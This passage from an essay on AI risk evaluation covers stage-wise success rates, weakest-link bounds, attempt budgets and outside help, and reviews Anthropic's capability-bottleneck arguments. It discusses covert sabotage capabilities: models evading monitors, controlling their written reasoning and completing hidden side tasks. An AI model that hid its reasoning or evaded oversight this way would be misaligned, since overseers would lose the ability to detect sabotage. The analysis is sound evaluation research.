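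Lin and colleagues found even less dependence when a model answered four unrelated questions in a row. The correlation between errors was 0.09 for mathematics problems in a shared conversation, with an interval that barely excluded zero. It was near zero for the other three combinations of question type and shared or separate conversations. But unrelated questions represent the stages of an attack poorly, because later stages use what earlier ones produce.

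One cause of dependence within a run is that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 12B worked correctly for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, which hid many of its past errors. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same project found this effect in models of different sizes, but not when they reasoned at length before answering. Current agents usually reason this way, so they may show less of this dependence.

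In the ALFWorld games, agents often recovered from an error too late to finish. After a first error, both agents got back to their earlier distance from the goal in about 60% of games, but the Qwen agent completed only 10% of the games in which it made an error, and the Llama agent 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing errors. Differences in difficulty could also contribute, since harder games would produce more errors and more failures.

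Dependence caused by earlier errors threatens stage trials less than these results suggest. Earlier mistakes, such as bad handoffs between agents, only make a real run's state harder to work from than a clean prepared one, so the trials err on the safe side by overestimating the chance of success. None of these experiments separately measured the more dangerous effect, in which a successful run carries forward something useful that the prepared state lacks.

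### Failure rates on longer tasks

How success declines with task length is also evidence about dependence. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under that model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks, as if the two hours were independent stages.

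*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents at controlled lengths in 10,664 runs. For 28 of 36 model and task-type combinations, the best-fitting curve multiplied the success rate by the same factor for each added unit of length. In the other eight, success declined in a threshold or cliff shape, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length. A constant factor means that surviving runs pass the next unit at the same rate, however many units they have already passed. It doesn't show that separate trials of that unit, started from a prepared state, would succeed at that rate.

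Ord has since revised the conclusion about METR's tasks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents' failure rates probably fall during a task. An agent that survived the first hour would then be more likely to survive the second, which looks like positive dependence.

Pooling tasks with different failure rates can produce the same pattern, as Ord warned in a footnote to the first paper. Suppose an agent's chance of surviving each hour is constant within every task, at 0.9 for half of the tasks and 0.1 for the other half. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, 50% at one hour would mean only 25% at two hours.

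Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves researchers usually fit to success by task length can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs provide more information. If the failure rate is constant within a task, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the rate falls during a task, the second hour is easier than the first, so succeeding in both one-hour runs is as hard as completing a single task longer than two hours. If the rate rises, it is as hard as completing a task shorter than two hours.

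Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model for which the data clearly supported a falling rate. In the first data release, the results suggested a rising rate for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the second release, the same comparison suggested a rising rate for three of five models. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, the results suggested a rising rate for none of ten models. The test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

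A changing failure rate would not prove dependence, since later parts of a task may be easier or harder than earlier ones. Still, the main evidence from task lengths for positive dependence within tasks largely disappears once you account for differences between tasks.

### Very low success rates

None of the studies discussed here measures dependence at success rates as low as those that matter for an inability argument. In the two-agent experiment, the agents passed about half of all missions or more. Steps in ALFWorld succeeded about 96% of the time. The rarest success in the milestone experiments was on "agent script", where one of 100 runs succeeded.

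Extrapolating from common successes to rare ones is unreliable because the result depends on which measure of dependence is assumed to stay the same. In the two-agent experiment with models from different companies, the correlation was 0.82. The odds ratio was about 107, so the second agent's odds of passing were about 107 times as high when the first had passed as when it had failed. If two stages each succeed once in 1,000 runs, the model passes both about once in 1,200 runs if the correlation stays the same, which is close to the weakest-link bound of 1 in 1,000, but only about once in 11,000 runs if the odds ratio does. Both rates are far above the one in a million given by multiplying the two stages' success rates.

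Counts of completed attacks don't reveal the dependence either. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. That result is consistent with an independent 96% chance of passing each step, but also with the model understanding the network in three runs and getting stuck in the other seven.

To check how accurate the product of the stage success rates is, an evaluator would need to test one dangerous task with both stage trials from human-prepared states and many full runs, all graded by the same criteria. None of these studies did that. If the end-to-end success rate were 5%, 400 full runs would yield about 20 successes, enough to detect a product that was several times too low. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the same precision would take about 200,000 full runs.

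## What the weakest-link bound supports in an inability argument

A developer who doesn't want to guess how stages depend on one another can still argue from the weakest-link bound:

1. Every run that completes the task passes a certain stage.
2. The share of real runs that pass this stage is no higher than the model's success rate in trials of it.
3. That success rate is at most $r$.
4. So the model completes the task in at most a fraction $r$ of runs.

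An evaluator who multiplies stage success rates must show that the three premises hold for every stage in the product and that passing the earlier stages doesn't make the next one easier. For a four-stage task, that requires four prepared starting states, four graders and four efforts to bring out the model's full ability. The weakest-link argument requires only one of each. In UNEVEN, where the stage rates are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, an evaluator could leave the first three stages untested and still claim an upper bound of 0.05. But if the trials of the last stage are faulty, that evaluator has no other results to support a bound.

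Premise 1 may be false because there may be unknown routes around the stage. Premise 2 is often harder to support, because a test shows what a model did with one set of prompts and tools, and someone else may get it to perform better with others. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats such tests as estimating a lower bound on how dangerous a model is. In the paper's framework, danger comes in levels, and the estimate is the highest level at which the AI passes a test. If the tests it would pass are scattered at random across the levels, with an average of $s$ per level, the estimate is at least $d$ levels too low with probability $e^{-sd}$. For $d = 1$, this probability is 37% when $s$ is 1 and 5% when $s$ is 3.

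An inability argument needs an upper bound, so the developer has to argue separately that more effort wouldn't raise the success rate much. METR's example protocol includes checking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's results. It also calls for a computing budget of at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. Refusals can lower scores too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran several biology tests on an earlier version of the model without its harmlessness safeguards, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

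### Thresholds and repeated attempts

A bound of 5% per attempt supports the claim that a model usually fails, but it is too weak to support the claim that the model almost never succeeds, which published risk tolerances require. Clymer and colleagues gave the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the whole deployment period. METR's example was a chance of less than 1% over a developer's lifetime, which might mean less than 0.1% for the next few increases in model scale.

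These tolerances cover periods in which many people could make many attempts. If each of $B$ attempts succeeds with probability at most $r$, the union bound gives

$$P(\text{at least one success}) \le B \times r.$$

For $r = 0.05$, the bound reaches 1 at twenty attempts, after which the argument rules out nothing. Twenty attempts cost $1,000 at $50 each, Thesis9's figure for the quickest run on one simulated network.

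Independent attempts would give the attacker a somewhat lower chance, 64%, of at least one success in twenty. But an organised attacker can reach the full $B \times r$. Suppose the weakest stage is finding the one account out of twenty that has a weak password, and each run tries a different account. Each run succeeds with probability 0.05, and the twenty together are certain to succeed.

The table shows how low $r$ must be for some combinations of tolerance and attempts, and how many stage trials with no successes are needed to establish that.

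| Tolerated chance of any success | Attempts | Highest acceptable $r$ | Failed trials needed at 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.01 | 368 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.001 | 3,688 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.0001 | about 36,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.000001 | about 3.7 million |

The evaluator has to count attempts at the weakest stage, not full runs, because an attacker who can save the state just before that stage may retry it many times without repeating the earlier stages. Attackers also learn from failures, so $r$ has to cover their later, better-informed attempts.

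Monitoring can keep $B$ small. Suppose each attempt has at most an $r$ chance of success given what came before, the defender catches each failed attempt with probability at least $c$, and being caught ends the campaign. The attacker then makes at most $1/c$ attempts on average, so the chance of ever succeeding is at most $r/c$. With $r = 0.05$ and $c = 0.5$, this bound is 0.1, however many attempts the attacker had planned. The argument then depends on the monitoring as well as on the model's inability.

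A developer should also decide in advance what to do if the limit is above the threshold. METR suggests either repeating the tests, with a correction for stopping early, or treating the model as above the threshold. Srivastava would call the claim "unresolved", a status that never counts as safe and rules out ordinary deployment when the possible harm is severe.

### When someone supplies the weakest stage

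The argument so far assumes that the model has to pass every stage itself. If a person or a tool does the weakest stage for it, the bound moves to the next weakest. For UNEVEN, the figures change as follows:

| Stages supplied from outside | Weakest-link bound | Independence product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.0081 |
| The hardest | 0.3 | 0.162 |
| The two hardest | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| The three hardest | 0.9 | 0.9 |

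Help with one stage makes the bound six times as large and the product of the rates twenty times as large. In EQUAL, where all four rates are 0.1, the bound stays at 0.1 until the helper has supplied every stage. In general, if helpers can supply any $j$ stages, the bound is the $(j+1)$th lowest rate, so the developer needs good evidence on $j + 1$ stages instead of one.

This affects how to divide the trials. Forty failures at a single stage give an upper limit of 0.088, but no limit if an attacker can supply that stage. With ten failures at each of four stages, thirty still count after the attacker supplies one stage, and the limit rises only to 0.116. If the attacker supplies two, it is 0.17. An evaluator worried about outside help therefore has a reason to spread trials across stages, even when it would otherwise be better to run them at the hardest stage.

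Outside help weakens inability arguments about misuse more than those about a model acting alone. Misuse involves a person by definition, and that person can give the model the stages it does well and handle the others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A novice, a trained expert and a state programme start at different heights, so the same model adds a different amount of risk for each. A low success rate for the model alone is little evidence of what any of them could do with its help. The evaluator needs the success rate for the person and the model working together, at a stage that this kind of person can't already do alone.

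A model acting alone has no such partner at the start, but it may find one. METR counts a system as autonomous even if it hires or manipulates people to get help. The evaluator can also test the model's ability to recruit help, as a second way to pass the weakest stage. If the model passes the last stage of UNEVEN by itself in 5% of runs and recruits a capable helper in 4%, the bound is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09.

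The main reply is that some stages are hard to outsource. CSIS points out that a model can explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. In biology, it describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But the laboratory work remained hard. In a trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing a series of practical stages. An attacker's need for secrecy also makes outsourcing harder, because anyone they recruit might go to the police.

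Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, doubt that tacit knowledge, the kind people learn by doing, is as strong a barrier as many safety assessments assume, and they warn that relying on it may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire the skill a missing stage requires, though an explosive is much easier to make than a pandemic virus.

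### Bottleneck arguments in Anthropic's documents

Anthropic's system cards, which describe the tests done on a new model, and its periodic risk reports contain arguments of this kind without giving a value for $r$. In each case, the argument is that the model lacks a specific ability the harm requires. Reading the documents from oldest to newest shows how well such arguments hold up as models improve.

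In 2025, Anthropic could no longer make the inability argument for known biological weapons. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require its stricter safeguards, and it released the model with those safeguards in place.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still argued inability for novel chemical and biological weapons. Its case for low risk depended on Claude Opus 4.6's limited capabilities because Anthropic had not extended its safeguards to all the relevant uses. The model scored 0.603 on a test of creative biology, far above the 0.14 scored by people with PhDs, but red-teamers found that it didn't consistently produce new insights and was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. When experts used it to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, the protocols had 5.6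 critical failures on average. Anthropic's criterion for ruling out the dangerous level of help was 1.8 or more.

Estimating the chance of success from an average number of failures again requires an assumption about dependence. Suppose a single critical failure ruins a protocol. If failures occur independently and follow a Poisson distribution, 0.4% of protocols have no critical failure when the average is 5.6, and 17% have none when the average is 1.8. If failures cluster, half of the protocols could have none while the other half have 11.2 on average, for the same overall average of 5.6. The share of protocols with no critical failure would be more informative than the average.

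The same report multiplies probabilities in words rather than numbers. It lists three events that a catastrophe would require: a well-resourced attempt to design such a weapon, success in developing it, and its use, deliberate or not. Anthropic calls each "individually unlikely" and the whole sequence "highly unlikely". This reasoning is sound if each probability is conditional on the earlier events. The probability of successful development is naturally understood that way, but it is less clear that the probability of use is. A group that has defied international law to build a weapon is much more likely to use one than an average group is, so multiplying by the unconditional probability of use would give too low a result.

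By June 2026, the inability argument was weaker. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company also changed the threshold, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. An inability argument would have been hard to defend under the old wording.

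The new wording is close to a weakest-link argument. Anthropic describes scarce expertise as the primary barrier to novel weapons and asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a few world-leading specialists. This assumes the attackers already have money, equipment and ordinary scientists, and that the bottleneck is the stage requiring the expertise they would find hardest to obtain. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. This is an objection to premise 1, because a model might make novel weapons possible by a method that doesn't need the specialist.

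The evidence that Mythos 5.1 lacked the specialist's abilities came largely from people who worked with it. Biology experts rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and Anthropic notes that no expert has yet given any of its models a 4, the rating for the insight of a world-leading expert. The model produced few new ideas, made scaling errors of an order of magnitude, and gave doses that turned out to be guesses. An exercise in planning a defence against an engineered crop disease weakens the case that the model lacked these abilities. Five teams took part, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the best of the other three beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the model had largely closed the expertise gap in that scenario.

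*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* supports the conclusion but criticises the evidence because it may come from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated help with chemical weapons. If nine randomly chosen experts all withhold the top rating, the share of such experts who would give it could still be as high as 34%, at 97.5% confidence. With three experts, it could be as high as 71%. The reviewers also estimate that people taking one of the automated tests had two to ten times the model's resources, which is relevant to premise 2, and they object that no outside party checked the finding.

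Later models have not clearly passed this bottleneck. In late September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no improvement on several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted results from a similar team exercise with Mythos 5.2. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the threshold but doubts that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

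A weakest-link argument is especially exposed to such a jump. If the next model masters the last stage of UNEVEN, the bound jumps from 0.05 to 0.3, even if no other stage rate changes. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels that track how far AI has reduced each bottleneck. The equivalent for a numerical argument is to publish the second-lowest stage rate along with the lowest.

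Anthropic's positions in late 2026 are as follows:

| Capability | What the company relies on | Ability the model is said to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards | None |
| Cyberattacks | Safeguards | None for most attacks |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Inability, with added safeguards | The judgment and originality of a leading specialist |
| Automating AI research | Inability | The work of experienced researchers |
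| Sabotage by the model itself | Inability as one of several claims | Acting without monitors noticing |

Leading developers can no longer make a general claim that their models are unable to carry out cyberattacks, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone. Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, is available to organisations that apply for access.

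On AI research, Anthropic argued that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its scientists and engineers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Mowshowitz disputes the same finding for Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3, a range that includes the doubling threshold.

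The sabotage argument also has a bottleneck, the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic begins its case with this claim in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one did. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the evidence, models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising what they do. Soon after the report, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the best models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing hidden side tasks, though it did not think this raised the overall level of risk.

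### Which number to report

Where an evaluator does have stage success rates, people can reasonably disagree about whether to publish their product or the lowest of them.

The argument for using the product of the stage probabilities is that the weakest-link bound ignores every stage but one, which makes it too loose to guide decisions. A developer who treated every model with a bound of 0.1 as dangerous would restrict many harmless ones, and restrictions have downsides. Anthropic points out, for example, that blocking every use relevant to novel weapons could hold back beneficial research in the life sciences. The bound also allows for the extreme case in which every run that would pass the weakest stage passes all the others too.

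The argument for using the bound instead of the product of the stage probabilities is that the product can be wrong by orders of magnitude without the data showing the error, and an evaluator can shrink the product by dividing the task more finely. Srivastava's rule is to record the risk that remains after safeguards as an upper bound or admit that there is no estimate.

Extreme alignment is unrealistic, but that doesn't justify using the product. It rules out only the top of the interval, and the product is near the bottom. In the household-chore experiments, the observed rate for fifty steps was about a sixth of the way from the product to the bound. The same fraction in EQUAL would give 0.017, or 170 times the product. There is no good reason to expect that fraction to carry over to rare successes, but it shows that a rate can be closer to the product than to the bound and still be many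 times the product.

The weakest-link bound is the better number for a claim of safety. The developer should report the product of the stage probabilities beside it and state that the product assumes the stages are independent. Often the choice between the two won't affect the decision. For UNEVEN, the bound is 0.05 and the product is 0.0081. Both are low enough if the developer tolerates a rate of 0.1 per attempt, and both are too high if it tolerates only 0.001. Dependence between stages affects the decision only when the tolerance falls between the two numbers, and the developer should then have to defend the independence assumption openly.

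### A report with both numbers

The "Implement paper" record of one of the Gemini models shows what such a report could look like. The limits are at 97.5% confidence.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | 0 passes in 40 trials, ten at each of four stages |
| Limit for one run, any dependence between stages | 0.088, or 1 in 11 |
| Limit for one run, if the rates may be multiplied | 1 in 16,600 |
| Assumption that separates the two | However the earlier stages went, the chance of passing the next is no higher than in trials from its prepared state |
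| Evidence for that assumption | None in this record, because no trial covers more than one stage |
| What both limits need | No route around the stages; real states no easier than prepared ones; independent trials; a serious effort to bring out the model's ability |
| Limits for ten fresh runs | 0.88, or 1 in 1,660 if the rates may be multiplied |
| Limits if a helper supplies any one stage | 0.116, or 1 in 650 if the rates may be multiplied |

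From this record alone, a developer can claim that the model fails more than nine runs in ten. A claim that it succeeds at most once in 1,000 runs depends entirely on the assumption in the fourth row.

The report can also state how wrong that assumption would have to be for the claim to fail. If passing the earlier stages multiplies the chance of passing each later stage by up to $c$, the limit of 1 in 16,600 grows by a factor of $c^3$, because three stages come after the first. It reaches 1 in 1,000 when $c$ is about 2.55. A developer who claims 1 in 1,000 from these forty failures is therefore assuming that runs that have passed the earlier stages are at most about two and a half times as likely as an average run to pass the next.
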